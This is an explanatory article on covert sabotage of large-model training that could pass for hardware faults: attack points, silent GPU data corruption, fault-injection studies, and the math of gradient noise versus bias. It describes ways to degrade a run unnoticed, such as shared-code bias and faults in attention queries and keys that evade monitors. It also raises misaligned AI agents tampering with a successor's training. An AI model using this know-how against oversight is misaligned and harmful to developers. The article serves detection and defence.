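# Sabotage of AI training that passes for ordinary instability

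## How large models are trained and where the process can be tampered with

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, on hundreds or thousands of chips until the model predicts text well. This takes weeks or months. Someone with access to the training process can sabotage a run without stopping it, so that the finished model is weaker than it should be or takes longer to produce. The same problems occur without sabotage, because chips return wrong results, code contains mistakes and engineers choose poor settings. A developer whose model turns out slightly worse than forecast may therefore be unable to tell whether someone tampered with the run.

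Hugging Face, which hosts and publishes open models, had a similar problem while training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, the run went smoothly for two days on 384 chips, and the logs showed no sign of a fault. Then, after about a trillion tokens (the word fragments models read), the engineers tested a saved copy and found that it performed worse than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same point, even though SmolLM2 had little more than half as many parameters. The loss, which measures the model's prediction error, was still falling. Test scores were still rising, but too slowly.

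The cause was accidental. SmolLM3 did not fit on one chip, so the engineers split it across two, and a bug gave both parts the same random seed, which correlated their starting values. The team found the bug within a day because it had already tested almost everything else and could train a smaller model with and without the split. It then discarded the trillion tokens of training and started again. If it had continued, the model would probably have been about as good as the old one at almost twice the cost. The loss and test scores would have looked the same if someone had planted the bug on purpose.

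The smallest shortfall anyone can notice depends on how accurate the forecast is. Developers fit curves to small runs and extrapolate to the large one, which can be very accurate. The model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, from the open training project Marin, records a forecast, registered in advance, that came within 0.2% of the final loss of a run with 25 billion parameters. Predicting which runs will fail is harder. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasting methods could use the settings and first fifth of each of 682 real runs to predict the rest. No method reliably identified the runs that would fail.

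A good reference curve can show when a fault began, but not whether anyone caused it deliberately. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker Cerebras compared the training run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model with the rescaled curve of a smaller one. The two diverged at about 60% of training, whereas the raw loss rose visibly only after 90%. The divergence coincided with a restart on a different allocation of machines, which led the team to a numerical fault in the code that computes the loss.

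### One training step

A step begins with a batch, a sample of the training text; for SmolLM3 a batch held 2.36 million tokens. The model predicts each next token and the software scores the predictions, which gives the loss. Working backwards through the model, the software then computes the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how each parameter should change to reduce the loss. In plain gradient descent the step ends with this update:

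$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

$\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. The gradient points towards higher loss, so the update subtracts it. A long run repeats this update millions of times.

Developers divide each batch among many machines. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each of $M$ workers holds a copy of the model, computes a gradient $g_{m,t}$ on its own share of the batch, and exchanges it with the others. All of them then apply the average:

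$$g_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_{m,t}$$

If one worker adds an error $\delta$ to its gradient, plain gradient descent moves the parameters by an extra $-\eta\delta/M$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $M$ is the number of workers. With a thousand workers, a modest error nearly disappears in the average. But averaging does not limit the size of $\delta$, so a single worker can in principle move the parameters anywhere. Averaging also does not reduce an error that all the workers share.

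Most large runs use a more elaborate rule for the last part of the step, the optimizer. A common one is AdamW. The version that Bergsma and colleagues give, rearranged to match the plain rule above, is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\frac{m_t}{\epsilon + \sqrt{v_t}} + \lambda\,\theta_t\right)$$

where $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients, $v_t$ a running average of their squares, $\lambda$ a factor that pulls parameters towards zero, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One consequence is that a wrong gradient outlives its step. At SmolLM3's setting each step keeps nine tenths of the old average, so a bad gradient still carries about a third of its original weight ten steps later. On the other hand, the division blunts a single enormous gradient, since that gradient swells the denominator too. SmolLM3's engineers also clipped gradients, which means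 scaling down any whose overall size exceeds a limit. Both measures restrain the length of a step. Neither repairs a step in the wrong direction.

The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which engineers can restart the run. It must include the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters. To recover from a fault, engineers need a checkpoint saved before it occurred. Bergsma's team corrected its code and resumed from a point before the curves separated. Hugging Face had no checkpoint from before the fault, because its bug had spoiled the starting values.

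Exchanging gradients at every step demands very fast connections, which distant sites lack. A method called DiLoCo gets round this by letting each site take $H$ steps alone and then send only the net change in its parameters. All the sites start from the same parameters, $\theta_{t-H}$. If site $m$ arrives at $\theta_{m,t}$, the average change, counted as start minus finish, is

$$\Delta_t = \theta_{t-H} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_{m,t}$$

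and a second optimizer treats it as if it were a gradient. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the need for sites to keep in step. A central synchronizer collects pieces of the model from whichever sites are ready, as long as there are enough of them, and merges the pieces. It gives more weight to sites that report having processed more tokens in fewer steps, then sends the result back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the scale of one trial: 12 billion parameters, four regions of the United States, and links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The Google team tested its design against simulated hardware failures, in which chips dropped out or ran at uneven speeds. A site that keeps pace and sends wrong numbers is another matter.

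### What counts as untargeted tampering

Untargeted tampering means altering a training run to degrade or delay the model, without planting a hidden trigger or choosing a particular output. The saboteur may still choose an area where the model will be weak, such as mathematics, but not the answers it gives.

The closest existing classification comes from a policy study by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*. They separate model sabotage, which degrades what a model can do, from model subversion, which makes the model itself serve the attacker. Subversion includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They also distinguish tampering from theft and denial of service. A thief copies the parameters and leaves the run alone. Denial of service takes machines out of use, and the developer knows it at once. Untargeted tampering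 does not fit neatly into these categories, because the attacker corrupts the run but the developer may experience the result as a delay.

Banerjee and Aarne, who have mainly poisoned training data in mind, consider sabotage relatively easy to detect through performance monitoring and benchmarks. They note that adding random noise to a model's parameters causes a sharp jump in loss compared with earlier checkpoints. They also doubt that states would spend much on sabotage until AI matters more to weapons. The SmolLM3 case partly supports their view on detection: benchmarks and comparison with a predecessor exposed the weak model, but finding the cause took a separate investigation. Banerjee and Aarne exclude from their scope the planting of bugs or inefficiencies in training infrastructure to slow development, which is the form much untargeted tampering would take. They call such attacks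 "quite plausible", especially in an arms race between the United States and China.

### Four points of access

**The link between sites.** Whoever controls a cable or router between two data centres can read anything that crosses it unencrypted. Under Decoupled DiLoCo, that would include the model's parameters, sent piece by piece, so an attacker could steal the model. The attacker can also sabotage training by altering, delaying or dropping messages. Authentication guards against alteration. The sender attaches to each message a code computed from its contents and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. An attacker without the key can still hold messages back, in which case the synchronizer carries on without that site's latest work.

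Authentication verifies who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the sender computed the right numbers. A corrupted machine holds a valid key, so it can send a false update with a valid authentication code.

**A participating machine.** In computer science, a Byzantine worker is a participant that may send anything, whether through fault or malice. Examples include a hijacked server and a chip with silent data corruption, which produces wrong results without an error signal. In data parallelism, such a worker has access to its own share of the data, a full copy of the model and the combined updates, but it can change only what it sends.

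Whether the honest machines can detect tampering depends on how the developer has divided the work. With data parallelism, each worker's gradients can be compared with the others', and robust aggregation, a family of rules for combining updates, uses this to limit the influence of a corrupted minority. With pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that the receiving machine has nothing to compare those results with. Even if it received only zeros, it could not tell whether someone had tampered with them, and it would pass the damage along. Running several pipelines side by side makes comparison possible again but requires more hardware.

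**The training software.** Training software handles the arithmetic more directly than a computer network does. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) showed in *(A)iSpy* that third-party add-ons to this software can read and change gradients, and that a signature on such a package proves its origin but not its behaviour. An outsider may not need to publish a package. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes attack exercises by IBM's security team in which stolen credentials were enough to change code that training machines later fetched and ran.

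Both of the accidents described above, at Hugging Face and at Cerebras, began in the software layer. If every worker runs the same faulty code, averaging does not dilute the error as it would with a single bad machine, and comparing the workers may not reveal it because their results match.

**An insider** is an employee who may legitimately hold any of the other three positions, and who can also change things that are not code, such as the learning rate, the data mixture, or the choice of checkpoint after a crash. Banerjee and Aarne stress that insiders also know where the monitoring has gaps. They worry about executives, who can often override security controls, and about junior engineers, who work on the training pipeline every day without attracting much notice. They also include AI agents, since a misaligned model that helps with AI research would have chances to tamper with its successor's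 training. They thought the models of the time were probably incapable of this, but expected that to change soon.

There is much less public evidence of insiders tampering with large training runs than reasoning about it. The most prominent recent insider case concerns alleged spying. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer faces a charge over a device hidden in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegation is true, it shows that an employee of a leading laboratory was willing to act against it covertly, though the alleged act falls short of sabotage.

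### Three kinds of harm

Slower learning is the least conspicuous problem. The loss falls and the scores rise, but the model gains less from each token than it should, as SmolLM3 did before the restart. A run can also fall behind schedule because it processes fewer tokens per second. This happened to SmolLM3 too, within hours of its first launch, when an overfull storage system began evicting training data. Engineers saw that drop at once because they monitor speed continuously, but finding the weak learning took two days and a comparison with another model.

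A loss spike is a sudden rise in training loss, from which the run may or may not recover. Divergence is a rise from which training does not recover without intervention. Both are easy to notice but hard to explain, because many things other than sabotage can cause them. Hugging Face found, for instance, that a single long, low-quality code file could fill an entire batch and make the loss jump.

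The third harm is a model that is weak at one kind of task even though its overall loss looks healthy. Developers knowingly make trade-offs between capabilities. When SmolLM3's engineers tried a data mixture with 25% code, scores on English benchmarks fell significantly, so they cut the share to 10%. A saboteur with access to the mixture could make a similar trade-off without documenting it.

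## Hardware faults that corrupt or slow training without an alarm

A worn-out chip can do much of what a saboteur could do to a training run. Most training takes place on graphics processing units (GPUs), and *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of GPU failure. In a crash, the program stops abnormally, for instance because it tried to read memory that does not belong to it. In a detected error, the hardware or software notices a bad result and halts the job before the damage spreads. Engineers learn of both immediately. Silent data corruption (SDC) gives no such warning, and training continues with the wrong number. A machine can also compute everything correctly but too slowly, which no test of correctness will reveal.

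In practice, these kinds of failure overlap. On the ByteDance clusters that Zheng's team works with, one GPU silently miscounted the tokens bound for each part of a model. The program continued with the wrong count and crashed a few lines later because two tables had different sizes. The error message pointed to correct code. Because hardware faults are rare, engineers who see such a message look for a bug, often for days or weeks before anyone suspects a chip.

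### How often it happens

The best-known figures come from older training runs. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and according to Zheng and colleagues the hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. Silent corruption accounted for roughly 1.4% of the failures. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports six such interruptions in 54 days, which is one every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its first Gemini models. Meta's figure, at least, covers only corruption that interrupted the run and was later traced to a chip.

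Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, went looking for the rest. They built a detector called AEGIS, which rechecks selected calculations while training continues, and ran it inside ByteDance's own jobs. Over 35 million GPU-hours it confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs:

$$\frac{35{,}000{,}000}{18}\approx 1.9\ \text{million GPU-hours per incident},\qquad \frac{1{,}900{,}000}{10{,}000\times 24}\approx 8\ \text{days}$$

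A run on 10,000 GPUs should therefore expect an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss of "not a number" (NaN), the value software returns when a calculation has no valid result. An operator who relied on such symptoms would think the cluster suffered one incident every seven weeks. A three-month run would have about eleven incidents, nine of them invisible. Anyone who tampered with the run by inserting occasional wrong numbers would add to that total.

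Eighteen incidents are too few to establish the rate precisely, though. Even if the incidents were independent, the count would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every five days to one every two weeks, and the uncertainty is wider than that because one bad chip can cause several incidents. The rate also fell as engineers removed the bad chips, from one incident every six days per 10,000 GPUs in the first half of the deployment (thirteen incidents) to one every two weeks in the second half (five incidents). The base rate therefore depends on the fleet and on when it is measured. A developer who wonders whether a run has had suspiciously many silent errors needs figures for its own machines, and must have started collecting them before the suspicion arose.

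The count is probably also a little low. To hold the slowdown to 0.86%, Lei's team ran the more compute-intensive checks only on a sample of calculations, and the detector did not cover every part of the model. By replaying jobs and reviewing unexplained failures, the team found one more defective GPU, which had erred in a part the detector did not cover. Another alarm was caused by the training software, which had read invalid data and written past the end of its allotted memory, producing errors that looked like those of a broken chip.

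### What defective chips are like

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed faults. Ten had failed a numerical check on real training work during offline tests, and 13 had disrupted live runs. Only a quarter of the faults were found before the chips went into service. Another quarter appeared within the first two months, a tenth within six months, and 40% after about a year. Once a chip began making errors, it usually got worse. The vendor's analysis points to electrical wear, in which heavy use gradually changes the resistance of the circuits until they produce wrong results. A clean test on the day of installation is therefore weak evidence that the chip still works correctly a year later.

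Whether a faulty chip makes errors depends on the computation it is running. One GPU got multiplications wrong only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. Another failed at every 64-bit multiplication and took 50 times as long as normal on each. The team tested four GPUs in several number formats. All four multiplied correctly in the two 16-bit formats common in training, but each failed in at least one other format. The errors ranged from wildly wrong values to deviations below a thousandth, which later calculations can easily absorb.

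The team then replayed on each GPU the work that had raised the alarm and counted how often the result was wrong again. The rate ranged from every replay on the worst chips to 10⁻⁶% of replays, or one in a hundred million, on the most elusive. No stress test of practical length will catch a fault that rare, and the standard tests, which run generic calculations, missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Lei and colleagues reported that the vendor's own diagnostics, after running for hours, caught only two of eight faulty machines. These machines were a hard sample because all eight had passed screening before they entered service. An earlier study had put the success rate of such diagnostics at about 70%.

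Other signs are of little help. Temperature, clock speed, memory error counts and the hardware's status registers looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs in Zheng's comparison. Memory has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware find and repair small errors, but arithmetic circuits have much less of this protection. The codes can also miss errors. Lei's team found a single flipped bit in one GPU's memory that had triggered no correction. A reboot can temporarily hide a fault. One GPU with a known memory fault passed every offline test immediately after restarting, but the fault was back a month later.

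During a training job at ByteDance, the loss spiked, so engineers went back to a checkpoint and ran the same training again. It spiked again, much as before, which suggested a bug or bad data. The third and fourth attempts ran smoothly, but of the ten runs they eventually made from that checkpoint, the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth also spiked, at completely different steps from the earlier failures. A coding error would normally appear at the same step each time, so the engineers concluded that a chip was at fault and removed the affected machines from the job. This reasoning distinguishes a bad chip from a bug, but it would not distinguish a bad chip from a person interfering at irregular moments.

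Rerunning the job on fewer machines does not reliably reveal a faulty GPU either. When Zheng's team moved a training job from 128 GPUs to 64, the loss changed more than it did because of a faulty GPU, since the software divides and orders its calculations differently at each scale. Even changing the network's layout shifted the loss. The team's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, avoids this problem by repeating the original work under conditions in which healthy machines produce bit-for-bit identical results.

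### Training on machines known to be faulty

A calculation error during training does not always make the model worse. To measure the harm, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for producing silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. With this compiler, healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the fault.

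For the first comparison of gradients, the team copied the healthy machine's parameters onto the faulty one after each step, which stopped errors from piling up. It then took the worst relative error over all steps $j$:

$$\max_j \frac{\lVert g'_j - g_j\rVert}{\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

where $g_j$ is the correct gradient, $g'_j$ the faulty machine's, and the double bars measure overall size. On the worst machine this came to 5.1%, and on 12 of the 15 it stayed below 2%. Inside the model, single values had sometimes been off by factors of a hundred or more, but there were so few of them that the gradient as a whole hardly changed.

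Next, the team let the errors accumulate. The loss curves of all 15 faulty machines looked the same as the healthy machine's, while the parameters drifted steadily away from the correct values. One machine made no mistake for 450 steps, and then its model began to drift as well. Most of the models drifted at about the same speed, although some machines erred far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the first errors only start the divergence, and that training's own sensitivity to small changes then widens it. If so, the distance between two sets of parameters is evidence that something differed, but a poor measure of how much damage was done.

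Silent corruption often did no damage, and on most machines it had no more effect than an ordinary change of random seed. The team also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, on sets of multiple-choice questions. On MathQA, which consists of mathematics problems, models from the faulty machines gave different answers from the healthy machine's model on as many as 42% of questions. Training on a healthy machine with the examples in a different order changed 57% of the answers. Accuracy was similar throughout.

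The exception was CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test. Loss spiked during fine-tuning on several faulty machines, and the models recovered from the spikes that occurred mid-training. On one machine, a spike occurred near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong. The model had scored 56% before fine-tuning and scored 91% when fine-tuned on the healthy machine.

These experiments could overstate the harm to a large run because each faulty machine did all the work for its model, with no averaging over thousands of healthy workers to dilute its mistakes. They could also understate it because the pretraining runs were short. None of those runs produced a spike, but Lei and colleagues describe an incident in a job on around 10,000 GPUs in which silent corruption caused sharp spikes in both the loss and the gradient, despite averaging across the cluster. The curves returned to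 normal after engineers removed the GPU and resumed training.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Defective machines are scarce, and nobody can choose where their errors occur, so three studies from 2026 injected faults into healthy training runs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) imitated intermittent faults, which come and go with temperature or workload. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) modelled permanent defects, some of which cause errors only occasionally. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied transient faults, which are one-off errors of the kind that radiation can cause.

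| Study | Model sizes | Where the faults went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters | Matrix multiplications on a single GPU | Loss after 10,000 steps rose by 0.08 to 0.12; recomputing the affected steps removed the rise |
| Tyagi and colleagues | 124 million and 355 million | Calculations on one of 16 GPUs, following patterns from a simulated chip | 57–76% of runs finished within 1% of normal quality |
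| Xia and colleagues | 124 million and 135 million; protection tested at 0.6 and 1 billion | Outputs of the model's components and their gradients | The faults that disturbed the loss most at first were not those that lasted longest |

How much a flipped bit matters depends largely on which bit it is. Computers store numbers in something like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, a flip of exponent bit $j$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by

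$$2^{2^{j}}$$

provided the result stays finite. For the lowest exponent bit ($j=0$) the number doubles. At $j=4$ it grows 65,536-fold. A flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the number by the same factor. Xia and colleagues point out that gradients are mostly small numbers whose exponents contain many zeros, so flips tend to enlarge them. This fits what Altenbernd and colleagues saw when they flipped each bit in turn: only exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss.

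Almost all the harm in Altenbernd's experiments came from faults in the backward pass, where the software computes gradients. The harm also depended on how often the faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, a small model had a loss of 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with a fault at one in ten steps, and 4.33 with a fault at one in a hundred. At one in a thousand, the effect disappeared. In longer runs, faults occurred about every hundred steps and lasted up to five steps. After 10,000 steps, these models were roughly 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind a healthy run. The researchers describe these fault rates as stress tests, far above any reported from production.

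They also found that gradient clipping can backfire. It replaces any gradient $g_t$ larger than a limit $\tau$ with

$$\tilde g_t = \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\,g_t$$

If a fault makes the gradient's norm infinite, gradient clipping scales the gradient by zero, and the batch contributes nothing to the update. The optimizer still moves the parameters, but only using its running average of past gradients. Altenbernd and colleagues argue that one bad worker in a cluster could cancel a step's work on thousands of machines, although they tested only a single GPU.

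Tyagi's team, mostly from the chip maker NVIDIA, tried to make the faults more realistic. It simulated the circuits of the company's H100 GPU, fixed single points in them at 0 or 1, and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. It then replayed such patterns in 7,664 complete training runs. The team measured quality by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity varied by up to 1% across healthy runs, so the team treated any difference within 1% as no change.

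Most runs survived, but the others failed in different ways. Some spiked and recovered. When faults were more frequent, the loss spiked and then kept rising. Some runs finished with a higher loss but never produced a NaN, which Tyagi and colleagues consider the most deceptive outcome in practice. In others, the loss curve was indistinguishable from normal while the parameters drifted. When the team gave its larger models two language tests, even those that had recovered or only drifted scored below the healthy ones. Ma's team, which compared its faulty runs with the effect of changing the random seed, had mostly found no such drop in performance, so it is still unclear how often a model with a normal-looking loss curve is weaker.

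The number format influenced whether a fault crashed the run, and so became known, or let it finish with altered quality. For the smaller model in the 16-bit format FP16, 17% of runs crashed and 11% finished with altered quality. In the 8-bit format FP8, 42% crashed and only 0.5% finished with altered quality.

The two studies seem to disagree about the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in the parameters' own gradients were nearly harmless, and that the worst effects came from faults in the forward pass and in the gradients that each layer passes back to the previous one. The number of GPUs probably explains part of the difference. Averaging across their 16 GPUs shrinks an error in a parameter's gradient, but errors earlier in the calculation do their damage before the averaging. Altenbernd used a single GPU, so there was no averaging to shrink the errors.

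The two studies also differ on how frequent faults must be to do harm. In Tyagi's runs, faults in up to 1% of steps left perplexity unchanged, and damage appeared from 5% upwards. Altenbernd's longer runs lost a third of their progress with faults starting in about 1% of steps. But Altenbernd's team deliberately targeted the most sensitive calculations, while Tyagi's spread faults across layers and types of calculation, as a real defect would. A saboteur with access can also choose where to place faults, so the resilience of training to random faults is a poor guide to its resilience to sabotage.

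*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) injected permanent faults into a gate-level model of a data-centre GPU and examined 600 million corrupted values. About half had become zero. Most of the rest were wrong but plausible numbers, and bit flips were least common in the exponent. Studies that flip exponent bits, or pick bits evenly at random, therefore make faults look more severe than they usually are.

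Only 1.01% of the corrupted values were NaN or infinity, the two results that training software commonly checks for. Such a check could still catch more than 1% of faults, because a fault that corrupts a million values triggers it if just one of them is NaN. Even so, the low percentage is consistent with ByteDance's experience that most incidents have no visible symptom.

### The largest disturbance is not the most lasting

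Xia and colleagues asked which faults leave a mark. They compared the loss $L$ of a faulty run with that of a clean run from the same starting point, and recorded both the largest gap at any step $t$ and the gap at the last step $T$:

$$D_{\max}=\max_t\,\bigl(L_{\text{fault}}(t)-L_{\text{clean}}(t)\bigr),\qquad D_{\text{final}}=L_{\text{fault}}(T)-L_{\text{clean}}(T)$$

To allow for chance, they divided each gap by the largest difference that they had seen between clean runs.

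The parts of the model ranked differently on the two measures. Attention weighs how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. It computes the weights from numbers called queries and keys, then uses them to combine other numbers, called values, that carry the content. Faults in the values, and in the layers that process the result, made the loss jump, but the disturbance faded as clean updates followed. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at the time but left the largest gap at the end.

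Xia and colleagues' explanation is that the attention weights must add up to one, so even a wildly wrong query or key can only redistribute attention, and the output keeps a normal size. Monitors that look for abnormal sizes or a jump in the loss therefore have little to detect. Meanwhile the model learns from the wrong words, which steers its later updates. The same ranking held when the team changed the layer, the frequency of faults and the number of corrupted values. The runs covered only about 800 to 950 steps, so the experiments cannot show whether the gap would last through a full-length training run.

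Based on this finding, the team built a scheme that protects some parts of the model more heavily than others. It computes queries and keys twice and compares the results, checks other parts for abnormal growth, and rescales gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. The scheme took 1.65% of running time on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 6.76% on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under heavy fault injection, unprotected training broke down completely, while protected runs ended within 0.001 of the loss without faults. When each injection corrupted only ten values, rescaling alone removed most of the damage.

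The scheme may work less well on chips with lasting defects, because its double computation relies on the error not repeating. When an alarm sounded in the experiments, the researchers repeated the work with the faults switched off. At ByteDance, every incident that AEGIS confirmed came from a chip with a lasting defect. Many such chips err so rarely that a second attempt would usually be correct, but one that fails every time could give the same wrong answer twice. Altenbernd and colleagues also left the fault out when they recomputed a step, so their full recovery is a best case too.

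### Machines that are merely slow

An error from one GPU among thousands usually shrinks in the average, but a delay does not. When workers combine their gradients at every step, all of them wait for the slowest, so the step takes

$$T_{\text{step}}=\max_m T_m$$

where $T_m$ is the time that worker $m$ needs. If one machine in a thousand takes 20% longer than the rest, the whole run takes about 20% longer. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids some of this because it does not wait for late sites. The finished model need be no worse for the delay, only later.

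Ordinary health checks do little to find these machines because they mostly test for correct results, not speed. *Guard*, a monitoring system from the 2026 MLSys conference, tests a machine's speed before it may join a job and keeps monitoring it during training. On large pretraining jobs, it cut the variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1% and raised the share of the chips' computing capacity in use by up to 1.7 times. The 1.7 figure is a best case, but it suggests how much capacity a cluster can lose without any formal failure.

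A slowdown may also come from the software or the network, where tests of single machines will not find it. *FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces activity through the whole training system and mainly diagnoses losses of speed. The tool ran on 6,000 GPUs for more than eight months. Such monitoring makes covert delay harder to hide, even if nobody installed it to catch sabotage. A saboteur's 5% slowdown is hard to see when step time differs by 20% between honest runs, but it stands out when the difference is 1%.

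## Tampering that slows learning or lowers final quality

Engineers can compare a machine's speed with its neighbours', but they have no similar benchmark for how much a model should learn from each token. A saboteur can therefore impair learning by corrupting gradients while every machine runs at normal speed. The corruption may be noise, which pushes the parameters in a different direction at each step, or bias, which pushes them in the same direction every time. The two are hard to tell apart from a single step, but they do very different damage over a whole run.

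### Noise and bias in a one-parameter model

A model with a single parameter $\theta$ is enough to show the difference. Let its loss be

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$$

The best value of $\theta$ is zero, and the curvature $h$ determines how steeply the loss rises on either side. The correct gradient is $h\theta$. Suppose the gradient that the software uses also contains a random error $\xi_t$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and a constant bias $b$. Honest training has random error too, because each batch is only a sample of the data, so added noise simply makes $\sigma^2$ larger. With learning rate $\eta$, each step gives

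$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(h\theta_t+\xi_t+b)$$

On average the parameter stops moving where the bias cancels the correct gradient, at $\theta=-b/h$. The noise keeps it jittering around that point. Each step multiplies the existing variance $V$ by $(1-\eta h)^2$ and adds $\eta^2\sigma^2$, so the variance settles where

$$V=(1-\eta h)^2V+\eta^2\sigma^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad V=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{h(2-\eta h)}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2h}$$

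The approximation holds when $\eta h$ is small. The average loss is $h/2$ times the sum of $V$ and the squared offset $(b/h)^2$:

$$\text{excess loss}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}+\frac{b^2}{2h}$$

Only the noise term contains the learning rate. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which removes most of the excess loss caused by noise but none of the excess caused by a bias. For example, with $h=1$, $\sigma=1$ and $b=0.1$, noise adds 0.025 to the loss and the bias adds 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.01, noise adds 0.0025 and the bias still adds 0.005, so the bias's share of the excess rises from a sixth to two thirds.

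Noise can still delay a run. If a saboteur doubles the noise variance and the developer halves the learning rate to compensate, the parameter needs about twice as many steps to cover the same distance. The AdamW optimizer slows down even if nobody changes a setting, because it divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, which noise increases. Where noise makes up most of the gradient, doubling its variance shortens the useful part of each step by about 29%.

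A real model has billions of parameters, and the loss curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Where the curvature $h$ is tiny, the eventual increase in loss from a bias, $b^2/(2h)$, can be large, but the parameters take roughly $1/(\eta h)$ steps to drift far enough to produce it, so the run may end before the full increase appears.

### An experiment with added noise

Rahaman and colleagues also used their malicious software add-on, which can read and change gradients, to add random noise to the gradients. They wanted to make the model slightly worse in a way its owner would blame on poor settings or bad luck. They tested this on nine combinations of image classifier and dataset, with three random seeds for each. Training stayed stable throughout, but average accuracy fell in all nine combinations, by between 0.1 and 2.9 percentage points, with a mean drop of 1.4 points.

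They argue that nobody could tell such a loss from run-to-run variance, the difference between untampered runs, without a controlled comparison. Their figures suggest that a modest comparison would often be enough, since in seven of the nine cases the drop was at least three times the spread among untampered runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the classifier VGG-16 lost 2.5 points, while its untampered runs differed by about 0.1. But a laboratory that trains one very large model has no untampered run to compare it with, and must rely on forecasts from smaller models.

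The experiment provides little evidence on whether larger models resist tampering better. Rahaman and colleagues report that ResNet-50 resisted the noise better than the smaller ResNet-18, but in their results ResNet-50 lost more accuracy on two of the three datasets, and the noise strength differed between the two models. Also, the three cases that used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, only fine-tuned models that were already trained.

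Rahaman and colleagues call the damage irreversible, because the noise continued to the end of training, when the remaining gradient was too weak to correct it. But in the one-parameter model, clean steps pull the parameter back towards its best value once the noise stops, slowly if the learning rate is low, which suggests the damage may be reversible. A developer that suspected noise could train a little longer on software it trusted and see whether the model improved.

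### Why averaging does not remove a shared bias

Averaging over $M$ honest workers cuts the noise variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/M$, but it reduces a bias only to the extent that some workers are free of it.

Suppose that 10 workers out of 100 shift their gradients by one standard deviation, all in the same direction. The average moves by

$$\frac{10}{100}\,\sigma=0.1\sigma,\qquad\text{while its ordinary noise is}\qquad\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{100}}=0.1\sigma$$

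In any one step, the shift is no larger than the sampling noise. Over 100 steps, however, the shifts add up to $10\sigma$, while the noise partly cancels and reaches only about $\sigma$. In the one-parameter model, a bias equal in size to the noise eventually raises the loss by about $2/(\eta h)$ times as much as the noise does, which is twenty times as much when $\eta h=0.1$.

The harm grows with the square of the bias, so a small group of corrupted workers does far less damage than a large one. If each corrupted worker sends errors of the same size, one in 100 does a hundredth of the harm that ten do. A saboteur with few machines therefore has to send much larger errors, which are easier to spot, or gain access to something all the workers share, such as the training code.

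### Replacing the average

Most research on this problem concerns federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or other participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. The server would ordinarily average these updates. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far any participant can move the model.

The median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, but drops a few of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Krum chooses one participant's entire update, the one closest to its neighbours. If at most $c$ of $m$ participants are corrupted, it chooses

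$$\arg\min_i\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2$$

where $u_i$ is participant $i$'s update and $N_i$ contains the $m-c-2$ updates nearest to it.

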